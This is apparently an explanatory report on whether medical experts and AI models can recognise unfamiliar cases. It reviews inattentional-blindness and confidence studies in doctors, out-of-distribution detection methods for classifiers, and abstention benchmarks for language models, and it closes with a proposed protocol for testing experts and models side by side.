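### Too few new cases in ordinary practice

Watching experts at work would avoid the problems of an artificial test, but new cases are rare. If a doctor sees 4,000 patients a year and one in 10,000 has a condition she has never met, she will see such a patient once every two and a half years. Estimating a hit rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 such patients, or 250 years of one doctor's work. Researchers could pool many doctors, but they would also need to find out what each patient really had, and some patients never get a correct diagnosis.

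False alarms make it hard for the doctor herself to learn. If she wrongly flags 1% of familiar patients, she raises about 100 false alarms for every patient with a new condition. Almost every time she follows up a feeling that something is odd, the patient will turn out to have a familiar condition.

One remedy is to add invented cases to the ordinary work of doctors who have agreed to this in general but aren't told when the cases will appear. Another is to read what doctors wrote at the time about the first patients with a disease that nobody had yet described. Researchers would have to include the patients whose doctors noticed nothing, and those patients are harder to find.

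### Successes that people remember

Much of the evidence that experts sense trouble comes from interviews. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers then questioned them about particular incidents and identified a range of signs the nurses had noticed. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed these findings with nurses at a second hospital and used them to write a training programme.

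Interviews like these are a good way to discover warning signs, but they can't show how often the nurses were right. Suppose a nurse looks after 500 babies, of whom 20 develop an infection. She worries about 12 of those 20 and about 48 of the other 480, so her hit rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate is 10%. Years later, she may tell an interviewer about several of the 12 babies she was right to worry about. She is less likely to recall the 48 who turned out to be well, and she may never have known that there was anything to notice in the 8 she missed.

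The radiologists who missed the breast mass had the same difficulty. In a University of Utah article, Williams says she thinks many of them were surprised to learn that they had missed something. If nobody had told them, they would not have known about the mistake and could not have recalled it later.

Even remembered successes are sometimes false. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

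Researchers can fix this problem by having the nurse record, before each baby's blood test, whether she is worried about that baby. Even then, they would be measuring early detection of an illness she has seen many times. To measure how well she recognises unfamiliar cases, they would need the same records for babies whose illness was new to her.

### A gorilla in a lung scan

In the best-known experiment on noticing, published in 2013, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT images for lung nodules, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last set. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the 24 radiologists (83%) missed it. Eye-tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice a visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something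 else.

The gorilla experiment tests whether radiologists notice an unfamiliar object, which they must do before they can judge that it is strange. A radiologist's hit rate is the probability that she notices the object multiplied by the probability that she then calls it unfamiliar. Only 17% of the radiologists noticed the gorilla, and presumably all of those who did knew that it didn't belong in a lung. Nearly everyone notices a single skin lesion in a close-up photograph, so the experiment doesn't help to estimate how many dermatologists would realise that they had never seen one like it.

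For radiologists, noticing something may matter more than knowing what it is. The radiologist Bruno told Radiology Today that their most common mistake by far is not seeing things, and that relatively few errors come from seeing something without knowing what it is. There may be few errors of this second kind partly because radiologists seldom see anything unfamiliar to them.

It is unclear whether expertise helps people notice the unexpected. Hults and colleagues give reasons to expect either result. Experts know what a normal scan looks like, so an anomaly may stand out to them. The task also takes less of their attention, which may leave more for noticing anything unusual. But novices are less sure where to look, so they may examine regions that an expert would skip.

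Experiments haven't settled whether expertise helps people notice the unexpected. In Drew's study, the four people who noticed the gorilla were all radiologists, and all 25 people without medical training missed it. If expertise made no difference, there would be about a 5% chance that all four were radiologists. A later study put three versions of a gorilla into X-rays for 51 chiropractic students. For each of the two most visible versions, 9 of 26 fourth-year students reported it, compared with 1 of 25 second-year students. But in an online survey of 699 anaesthesiologists and residents, only 34 reported a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart, and experience made little difference. The survey asked only for general comments, which may partly explain why so few reported it.

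Experienced police officers did better than trainees at noticing something relevant to their work. During a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But a gun is a familiar danger to police officers, so this doesn't show that they recognise unfamiliar cases either. Experience also doesn't always help people notice something relevant. A breast mass is clearly relevant to a radiologist, yet Williams and colleagues found evidence, though only moderate, that experience made no difference to detecting one. Their data were about three times as likely if experience made no difference as if it did.

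Hults and colleagues suggest that noticing unexpected objects may not be an ability. A meta-analysis of 38 articles found little relation between people's scores on standard cognitive tests and whether they noticed such objects. If chance largely determines who notices, a hospital can't solve the problem of missed objects by hiring better observers, but it could have a second person look at the scan with a different question in mind.

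### Rare targets

People also tend to miss things they are looking for when those things rarely appear. Hults and colleagues cite experiments on this effect by Wolfe and colleagues. An airport screener, for example, knows what a gun looks like but may go a long time without seeing one in a bag.

Some of these misses may be the result of sensible reasoning about base rates. Suppose a faint shape is ten times as common in scans with a tumour as in scans without one. If half of all scans show a tumour, the shape raises the odds to 10 to 1 in favour. If only one scan in 100 does, the odds are 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. A radiologist who reports a tumour only when it is more likely than not will report the shape where tumours are common and ignore it where they are rare. Her eyesight and knowledge are the same in both places. (She should use a lower threshold if missing a tumour is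 worse than raising a false alarm.)

Experiments on rare targets suggest that the share of unfamiliar cases in a test could change its result, although they don't test recognition of unfamiliar cases, because people know what they are looking for. Experts may be more likely to flag an unfamiliar case in a test where a fifth of the cases are unfamiliar than in a clinic where they meet one in several thousand. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report the share of unfamiliar cases and whether the experts knew it.

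### Confidence on difficult cases

An expert who recognises that a case is beyond her should become less confident. *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (Medical Xpress, 2013) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues asked 118 physicians to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder, and to rate their confidence. *Study physician confidence not linked to diagnostic accuracy* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the physicians were right on 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones.

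Confidence fell by less than a point on harder cases, even though accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points. The drop in confidence is unlikely to be due to chance, so Medical Xpress goes too far in saying that confidence had no association with difficulty.

The averages could also hide large differences between physicians. An average drop of 0.8 points in confidence could mean that every physician lowered her rating by 0.8, or that one in five lowered hers by four points and the rest didn't change theirs. In the second case, some physicians would have had a clear sense that something was wrong. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by reporting how much each physician's confidence changed.

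Even a full set of individual ratings would measure how well physicians sense that a case is difficult, rather than that it is unfamiliar. A physician may have seen a disease several times and still miss it because it looks like a more common one. To turn the study into a test of recognition, researchers would need to know which of the diseases each physician had seen before, and add familiar cases that were just as hard.

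The result still matters for patients, because physicians who were more confident asked for fewer tests. The physicians wanted more reference material for the harder cases, but CRICO's *Bold and Wrong* reports that they mostly didn't seek more tests or consultations. So even if doctors can ask for help on an answer sheet, they won't always do so when they need it. Other studies of diagnosis have also found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, whatever the doctor's experience.

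### Where Kahneman and Klein agree

Kahneman and Klein approached the subject from opposite directions. Klein studied experts at work, beginning with firefighting commanders. The commanders had no time to compare several plans, so they usually thought of one, imagined how it would unfold, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. More than a decade of experience had taught them to notice signs that a house was likely to collapse. Klein is interested in experts who meet an unfamiliar situation while doing their usual job, and he considers the ability to recognise such a situation a mark of real expertise.

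There is little evidence for that last claim. Kahneman and Klein cite books by the doctors Atul Gawande and Jerome Groopman, which describe physicians who realise that a patient fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Such accounts show that experts sometimes recognise an unfamiliar case, but not how often they do so or how many false alarms the same physicians raise.

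Kahneman's doubts date from his time in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching and interviewing a candidate, he felt sure he knew how the man would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the "illusion of validity".

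Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein accept two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition in their joint article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*. The expert's field must contain reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Firefighting and medicine largely meet the first condition. Long-term political forecasting does not, so experience can't produce skill there. A firefighter's intuition can also fail in a skyscraper fire where the steel's heat shielding is damaged, because he has had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

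This account suggests how an expert could recognise an unfamiliar case without having seen one like it. A nurse who has watched thousands of healthy babies knows what is normal and may notice a departure from it, whatever the cause. But she gets poor feedback on unfamiliar illnesses, because they are so rare that most of her alarms will be false. So it is uncertain whether medicine meets the conditions for this skill, even if it meets them for diagnosing common diseases.

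Kahneman and Klein reconcile their positions by separating two kinds of judgement. An expert who senses that a situation is odd is detecting something in the world that breaks a familiar pattern. To judge whether her own intuition is sound, she has to look inward, which people do badly because correct and faulty intuitions feel the same. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, but about half of the students tested at top universities got it wrong. Confidence often depends on how well the available facts fit together, so people can become very sure from weak evidence that repeats the same information.

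Experts probably recognise unfamiliar cases that look strange much more often than those that look ordinary. A dermatologist is likely to notice a rash unlike any other, but a doctor may confidently diagnose flu when a new disease begins with a cough and a fever. Researchers could test this by including both kinds of case and reporting a separate hit rate for each. An average over the two would depend mainly on how many of each kind they included.

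### Why experts misjudge the limits of their skill

Professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may judge a company's prospects well without being able to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

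The analyst has little reason to notice where her skill ends. She gets regular feedback on her short-term judgements, which makes her confident, while feedback on her long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. A good sense for unusual companies wouldn't help her notice, because she knows this company thoroughly and only the question is beyond her skill.

Experts in some other fields seem better at staying within their limits. The engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists Klein studied usually refused to make judgements outside their own area. They worked with standard methods and clear feedback, faced direct consequences for errors, and knew who the better-qualified experts were. But a structural engineer can tell from the subject alone that a question belongs to a chemical engineer. Noticing that one bridge among hundreds behaves in a new way is much harder.

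Kahneman and Klein also repeat the saying that true experts know when they don't know, and add that non-experts certainly don't. The saying can't be tested if anyone who misses an unfamiliar case no longer counts as a true expert. To avoid this, researchers have to choose the experts before the test, by their record or their colleagues' opinion, and count all of their misses.

### Routine and flexible expertise

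Psychologists distinguish routine expertise, which means solving the usual problems quickly and accurately, from flexible or adaptive expertise, which means changing one's method when a problem calls for it. A doctor's long record of success on ordinary cases is evidence of routine expertise, but the doctor might be good or bad at handling unfamiliar cases.

Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do. But when researchers place the pieces at random, Luchins reports, masters do little better than novices. Masters have learned between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns that occur in real play, and a random board contains few of them. The experiment shows that expertise can lose most of its value on unfamiliar material, but it doesn't test whether experts notice that the material is unfamiliar. A master could probably see at a glance that the position didn't come from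 a real game and still be unable to remember it.

Luchins thinks experience makes doctors more flexible. He argues that a doctor needs clinical expertise to judge which features of a patient call for a departure from the rules. His example of a racehorse with a broken leg doesn't show that this judgement takes expertise, because the case is as easy to judge as Meehl's professor with a broken leg. He also gives no figures on how often experienced doctors are right to depart from a rule.

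The M-ARC questions, which are designed to trap people who answer from habit, come closer to testing flexibility. Physicians avoided the traps more often than the language models of 2025 did, so at least some physicians can set aside a familiar answer when the facts contradict it. But the questions covered familiar medicine, and the score counted only correct answers, so a physician who sensed that something was wrong but still chose the wrong option got no credit.

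It is not known whether experts can generally tell when a case is new to them. The interviews show that some experts notice some anomalies, but not how reliably they do so. The gorilla, rare-target and confidence experiments show that experts can miss what is in front of them and remain confident when they are wrong, but none measured how often experts flag an unfamiliar case that they have seen clearly. Anyone who wants to rely on doctors to catch cases that are unfamiliar to a model would have to test those doctors on that kind of case.

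## Testing whether a model signals that a case is unfamiliar

An ordinary classifier only scores each class in its training data, so it has no output that means "unfamiliar". To get a warning from it, a developer computes a number from those scores, or from the network's internal representation of the case, and flags any case whose number crosses a threshold. Researchers can then measure the warning's hit rate and false-alarm rate on thousands of familiar and unfamiliar cases. Language models can also generate text declining to answer, so researchers test them with questions that have no good answer.

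### Warnings from a classifier's scores

Suppose a skin classifier gives an image raw scores of 6 for mole, 1 for melanoma and 0 for basal cell carcinoma. To turn these into probabilities, it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The three results are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1.0, so the probability of a mole is 403.4 ÷ 407.1, or 0.99. The simplest warning signal is this top probability. If z_c is the raw score for class c, the signal is the largest value, over all classes, of

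exp(z_c) ÷ Σ exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over every class k. A low value triggers the warning.

A second image gets raw scores of 3, −2 and −3. Each score is three points lower than for the first image, which divides every exponential by about 20 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A developer who looks only at probabilities can't tell the two images apart, but the raw scores differ. The developer can use the largest raw score as the signal, or the logarithm of the summed exponentials, log Σ exp(z_k), which the energy score is based on.

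| Raw scores | Top probability | Largest raw score | Log of summed exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 3, −2, −3 | 0.99 | 3 | 3.0 |

A detector that flags values below 4 would flag the second image and pass the first, but the second image could still be familiar. Standard training penalises a network according to its probabilities, which are the same for both images, so it doesn't directly require familiar images to have high raw scores. They often do, but the developer has to check this for each classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that the top probability alone remains highly competitive even on newer benchmarks, so the extra information in the raw scores doesn't always help.

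### Distance, disagreement and an "other" class

Just before it computes the scores, a network represents each image as a list of numbers called features. Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features lie from those of the training images. The developer calculates the average features of each class, μ_c, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. For a new image with features f, the signal is the smallest value, over all classes, of

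(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

A large value triggers the warning. Suppose moles average zero on two unrelated features, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 3 on the second. An image three units from the average scores 9 if the difference is on the first feature but only 1 if it is on the second, because moles often differ that much on the second.

A developer can also train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. The usual formula relies on entropy, which is 0 bits when a prediction is certain and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two classes:

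disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

If two networks both give melanoma a 50% chance, both terms are 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. Both predictions imply that the image is ambiguous. If one network gives melanoma 90% and the other gives it 10%, the average prediction is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The disagreement is therefore 0.53 bits. In principle, the disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty separately from aleatoric uncertainty. Manchingal points out that researchers often measure disagreement by variance instead, which makes results from different methods hard to compare.

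The remaining approach is to show the network some foreign images during training. The developer can give them an extra class of their own, labelled "other". In a variant called outlier exposure, the developer keeps the original classes but trains the network to spread its probability evenly whenever it sees a foreign image. An eight-way skin classifier would learn to give each disease 12.5%. The training minimises

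loss on familiar images + α × loss on foreign images,

where α sets how much the foreign images count.

### High confidence on new classes

To compare detectors, researchers often set the threshold so that each detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar cases, then count how many unfamiliar cases it misses. Li and colleagues did this with 14 models trained on ImageNet, testing four signals based on the models' outputs: top probability, largest raw score, energy score and entropy. On average, the detectors missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

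Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to these signals will solve the problem, because neither measures whether an image comes from a different population. A low top probability means that the network is uncertain which of its training classes the image belongs to, and a large distance means that the image has unusual features.

In one experiment, a small network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. The features that separate cats from trucks and aeroplanes also apply to dogs, and training did not require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

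The opposite error occurs when a familiar image is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of new classes, the AUROC of the output-based signals was only about 0.6. A test should include ambiguous familiar cases, because without them a detector that responds only to ambiguity can appear to recognise unfamiliarity.

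Li and colleagues found similar failures with text. They tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another on two collections of examples from outside its training data. At the same threshold, more than 90% of these examples passed without a warning. This is less worrying for one collection, SNLI, which uses the same three labels as the training data. The model may have judged many of the SNLI examples correctly, and a warning on a correct answer would only have wasted time.

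Skin classifiers had shown the same weakness earlier. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained a network on melanomas and moles, then tested it on two kinds of keratosis that were not in the training data. The network was less confident on the keratoses than on moles, but roughly as confident as on melanomas. Any confidence threshold that flagged most of the keratoses as unfamiliar would therefore have flagged most of the melanomas too.

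Young and colleagues also tried a training method called the gambler's loss, which lets the network hold back part of its bet on each diagnosis. Networks trained this way were no better than those with standard training at choosing which cases to decline, and they didn't decline keratoses more often than melanomas. One likely reason is that the training images showed only melanomas and moles. A network can learn from these images which melanomas look like moles, but none of them shows a case where both answers are wrong.

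### Detecting the hospital instead of the disease

A distance signal that separates very different kinds of images well can still be poor at detecting an unfamiliar disease. Torop, Ghimire and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Approaches for Out-Of-Distribution Dermoscopic Lesion Detection*, used the training images from the 2019 skin challenge but withheld the two rarest diseases, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. They trained a network on the other six without using the labels, then tested how well two distance measures detected the withheld diseases. The AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.68. The same methods scored between 0.84 and 0.99 on an easy standard benchmark, where the task is to separate small photographs of animals and vehicles from pictures of house numbers. A developer who had tested only on that benchmark would have greatly overestimated how well the methods would work in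 a skin clinic.

Torop and colleagues then checked whether distance could separate images from Vienna and Barcelona. The AUROC was about 0.95, even though the network had been trained on images from both hospitals, and it was just as high when they compared only moles. A detector of this kind would flag a common mole photographed elsewhere much more reliably than a disease absent from the network's training data.

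The withheld diseases were also easier to detect among Vienna's images, where the best AUROC was 0.79, than among Barcelona's, where it was 0.64. To find out what a detector responds to, researchers should test it on familiar diseases from a new hospital and on new diseases from a familiar hospital, and report the two results separately.

### Why the obvious remedies fall short

Larger models trained on more varied images do better, because they learn more features that might distinguish a new class. Li and colleagues tested the limits of this by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information a real detector wouldn't have. Even when the features came from the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale image data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of new classes stayed below 0.95. The best of six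 ordinary detectors scored lower. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. That claim is a little strong, because their classifier could only draw a flat boundary through the network's final features. A more flexible method, or one that used earlier layers, might do better.

Disagreement between networks also becomes a less reliable sign of unfamiliarity as the networks see more familiar data, because they settle on the same answers even for images from outside that data. Li and colleagues showed this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, averaging over many plausible versions of its final layer. With more training data, the versions became more alike and detection of new classes got worse, although those classes were as unfamiliar as before.

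An "other" class works when the developer can guess which unfamiliar cases will turn up. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The network correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but did badly with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A skin clinic could use the method well for scars, warts and rashes, which it knows it will see, but the method protects much less against anything nobody thought to include.

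Outlier exposure helped Li and colleagues' network detect most kinds of new classes, though not handwritten digits. But its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar classes was more than 10% lower than with standard training. Outlier exposure had trained it to give low confidence to a wide range of images, including some that it could otherwise have classified correctly. A hospital that wants its model to work with a new camera may therefore have to accept that it will be worse at detecting new diseases.

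### Models that estimate how likely an image is

Generative models seem better suited to the task because they learn how probable an image is instead of which label to give it, but flagging images with low probabilities can miss unfamiliar ones. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had learned from.

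A strange case can be more probable than any single ordinary case. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Yet 100 heads would be surprising, because vastly more sequences have about 60. A detector that flags improbable sequences would pass the 100 heads and flag the ordinary results.

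Li and colleagues add that a more accurate generative model can be a worse detector. In their example, familiar cases follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar cases follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that describes the familiar cases perfectly gives −2 and 2 the same probability, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC works out at 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 would rank higher values as more unfamiliar, and its AUROC would be 0.92.

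By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a case is unfamiliar depends on how common its features are among unfamiliar cases, relative to how common they are among all cases. A generative model trained on familiar cases doesn't estimate the first quantity. Researchers have proposed corrections, including measures of how typical a case is, but Li and colleagues argue that the choice between such measures can be arbitrary.

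### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm trained only on familiar cases can be guaranteed to learn to detect unfamiliar ones. In their setting, future cases are a mixture of the two, and the algorithm is given neither the proportions nor any information about what the unfamiliar cases look like. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest its type of classifier can achieve on every mixture under consideration.

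They proved that no algorithm can do this when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap in some of the mixtures. Suppose 5% of familiar skin images show a pink patch, and half the images at each of two clinics are unfamiliar. At one clinic, none of the unfamiliar images shows a pink patch, so the best rule is to pass images with one. At the other, 90% of the unfamiliar images show a pink patch, so the best rule is to flag them. The training images are the same for both clinics, so an algorithm has to produce the same rule for both and will do worse than the best rule at at least one of them. More training images don't help, because they are all familiar.

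Detecting unfamiliar cases can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of an earlier paper, shows that a basic type of neural network can learn to separate non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values. But the guarantee holds only as the training set grows without limit, and no hospital will collect more than a tiny fraction of all possible images.

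Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that different situations need different detectors, rather than one algorithm for all of them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, called non-uniform learnability, which allows the amount of training data needed to differ from one problem to another. A hospital may therefore be unable to work out from these positive results how many images it needs.

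### The case for using detectors anyway

Garov and Chaudhuri say that detection works reasonably well in practice despite the pessimistic theory, and the results on easy benchmarks support them. If someone uploads a photograph of a car to a skin classifier, a distance signal will probably catch it, and catching such mistakes is useful. Li and colleagues themselves accept that training on many classes generally improves detection.

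Defenders can also reply that a hospital wants to avoid wrong answers, whatever their cause. Flagging an ambiguous but familiar image is an error in a test of unfamiliarity, but it may lead to the right patient seeing a specialist. On this view, the overlap between ambiguity and unfamiliarity that Li and colleagues criticise is partly an advantage. This reply doesn't cover the keratoses and dogs, where the networks were confident or the features looked ordinary, but the answers were certain to be wrong because the correct class was missing.

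A developer can reasonably use one of these signals after testing it on the kinds of unfamiliar case the model is likely to meet. The threshold has to be set on familiar cases before the test, because adjusting it or choosing the signal after seeing the unfamiliar cases fits the detector to them. Li and colleagues found that the features most useful for detecting one collection of unfamiliar cases often made detection of another worse, so a good result on one kind of unfamiliar case is weak evidence that the signal will work on another kind.

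### Questions that a language model should not answer

A language model's answer can express doubt directly, with "I don't know" or a request for more information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, which mix unanswerable questions with answerable ones. The unanswerable questions are of six kinds, illustrated by the examples below.

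| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? |
| False premise | In what year did Einstein land on the Moon? |
| Stale | Who holds this record now? (It changed hands after training.) |
| Subjective | Is city life better than country life? |
| Missing context | A mathematics problem without its figures |
| Unclear intent | Who won the cup? |

Only the stale questions in AbstentionBench depend on something that changed after the model was trained. A problem with missing figures may be of a very familiar type, but nobody could solve it. The benchmark therefore tests abstention more than recognition of unfamiliar cases. The two are related, because a model that answers when a question leaves out essential facts is unlikely to be more careful when those facts are missing from its training. But a model could decline every incomplete problem and still give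 a confident wrong answer about a new disease.

Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added caveats or pointed out what made the question unanswerable. Their main measure was recall (the hit rate), which is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Recall ranged from almost 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a medical set. The main problem was too little caution, since models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

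Versions of Meta's Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average. On the stale questions, models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to abstain less.

Another language model decided which responses counted as abstention, and it agreed with human judgements 88% of the time. If it was equally likely to misclassify an abstention and an answer, a true hit rate of 90% would appear as about 80%, and a true rate of 10% as about 20%. Such errors make models look more alike than they are and may hide some of the effect of model size. Kirichenko and colleagues checked the judge on responses from two models without special reasoning training, so its accuracy on the reasoning models may have been higher or lower.

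### Whether reasoning training helps

Training a model to work through problems step by step can make it less likely to abstain when a fact is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models from which developers had built them, so that each pair had the same size and original training data. The reasoning versions were more accurate on answerable mathematics and science questions, but they abstained 24% less on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, which the reasoning training had concentrated on.

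More reasoning didn't reliably make models abstain more often. Kirichenko and colleagues capped one model's reasoning at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text). As the limit rose, accuracy improved, but abstention stayed the same on one set of problems and fell on another. The model often made up the missing figures and solved the resulting problem. The researchers also varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, with mixed results.

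The written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but don't show this in their answers. If that is right, part of the failure is that the models don't use some relevant information they already have. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that an instruction describing when not to answer increased abstention without many more false alarms. They doubt that such an instruction fixes the underlying weakness, but the increase shows that instructions can change a model's result, as the checklist seemed to do for the radiologists.

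### Medical questions with no right option

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a medical test that measures whether models' answers reflect the limits of their knowledge. Some of its questions lack a correct option, and others can't be answered from the information given. The twelve models tested often failed to identify either kind of question and had difficulty adjusting their confidence.

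A newer model did much better but still missed many of these questions. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the 1,373-question test with two OpenAI models.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| AUROC of confidence, right against wrong answers | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Noticed that the correct option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
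| Noticed that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 was overconfident by about 6 points, compared with 23 for GPT-4.1-nano, and its confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers were right. But it missed 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence was still high when it was wrong. The comparison doesn't show how much models improved over time, because GPT-4.1-nano is a smaller, cheaper model than GPT-5.5. The published summary also gives no false-alarm rates, so some of GPT-5.5's higher hit rates could come from choosing "none of these" or "unknown" more readily, though its high accuracy limits how often those choices could have been wrong.

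### Repeated answers and stated confidence

Someone who can't see inside a language model can ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. If seven of ten answers are "pneumonia" and three are something else, the disagreement is a warning. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, tested this with seven models that anyone can download and run. Disagreement was a useful sign of an unreliable answer, but it missed errors that a model repeated with confidence. The researchers recommend using disagreement to decide which answers to check first, and warn against treating agreement as proof that an answer is right. Comparing several image classifiers has the same weakness, because they can all mistake the same dog for a cat.

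Stated confidence is another possible signal, but its calibration can worsen on new material. In *Predictive metacognition*, researchers fine-tuned language models to monitor their own answers. On a different set of questions, calibration worsened for every model, though less for the fine-tuned ones. The researchers took this as evidence of a general skill in self-monitoring. However, the models were more accurate on the new questions. Calibration error doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, so some of the models may have underestimated how well they would do. The new questions had also been public for years, so they were unfamiliar only in relation to the fine-tuning.

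### Training language models to decline

*Twin Worlds* (2026) notes that developers train language models mainly to do well on benchmarks, which does little to reward admitting ignorance. Several projects in 2026 changed the reward. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models abstain better on incomplete tasks when training rewards efficient reasoning. *EARS* (2026) describes another system, Abstain-R1, whose training rewards both declining an incomplete request and asking a suitable question about it. So the drop that Kirichenko and colleagues measured may come from rewarding only definite answers rather than from reasoning itself.

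*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) rewards a model for abstaining and varies the size of the reward, c, from 0.2 to 0.8. A sentence in the prompt sets how cautious the model should be. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above c, which is 20% at the lowest reward and 80% at the highest. The paper tests the method on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, 3,678 of them unanswerable. Varying the reward gives researchers several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates instead of one, which makes it easier to compare models that abstain often with models that rarely do.

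The reward works as intended only if the model accurately estimates its chance of being right on unfamiliar questions. If it estimates a 90% chance for a question about a new disease when the true figure is 20%, it will answer even when abstaining earns a reward of 0.8. Researchers can check for this by leaving whole categories of questions out of the abstention training and measuring how often the model declines to answer questions in those categories.

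## Scoring experts and models in one test of recognition

To compare how well experts and models recognise unfamiliar cases, researchers need both to judge and flag the same ones.

### Running the test

Suppose a skin clinic wants to know whether its dermatologists or a classifier would be better at noticing unfamiliar cases. Researchers could test this as follows.

1. Record each participant's exposure history. For the model, this is a list of its training data, including the data behind any ready-made network it was built on. For a dermatologist, it is her training, the kinds of patients she sees, and her answers to a questionnaire some weeks earlier about which conditions she has met.
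2. Assemble familiar easy cases, familiar hard cases and unfamiliar cases. Specialists who aren't taking part can grade the difficulty. As far as possible, all three groups should come from the same clinics and cameras.
3. Fix the scoring before anyone sees a case. This includes the cost of each kind of error, the model's threshold for flagging a case, and who decides the correct answers.
4. For every case, collect a diagnosis, a confidence from 0% to 100%, a rating from 1 to 6 of how unlike past cases it seems, and a decision to answer or refer. Participants should give a diagnosis even when they refer the case. Otherwise they could raise their accuracy by referring everything difficult.
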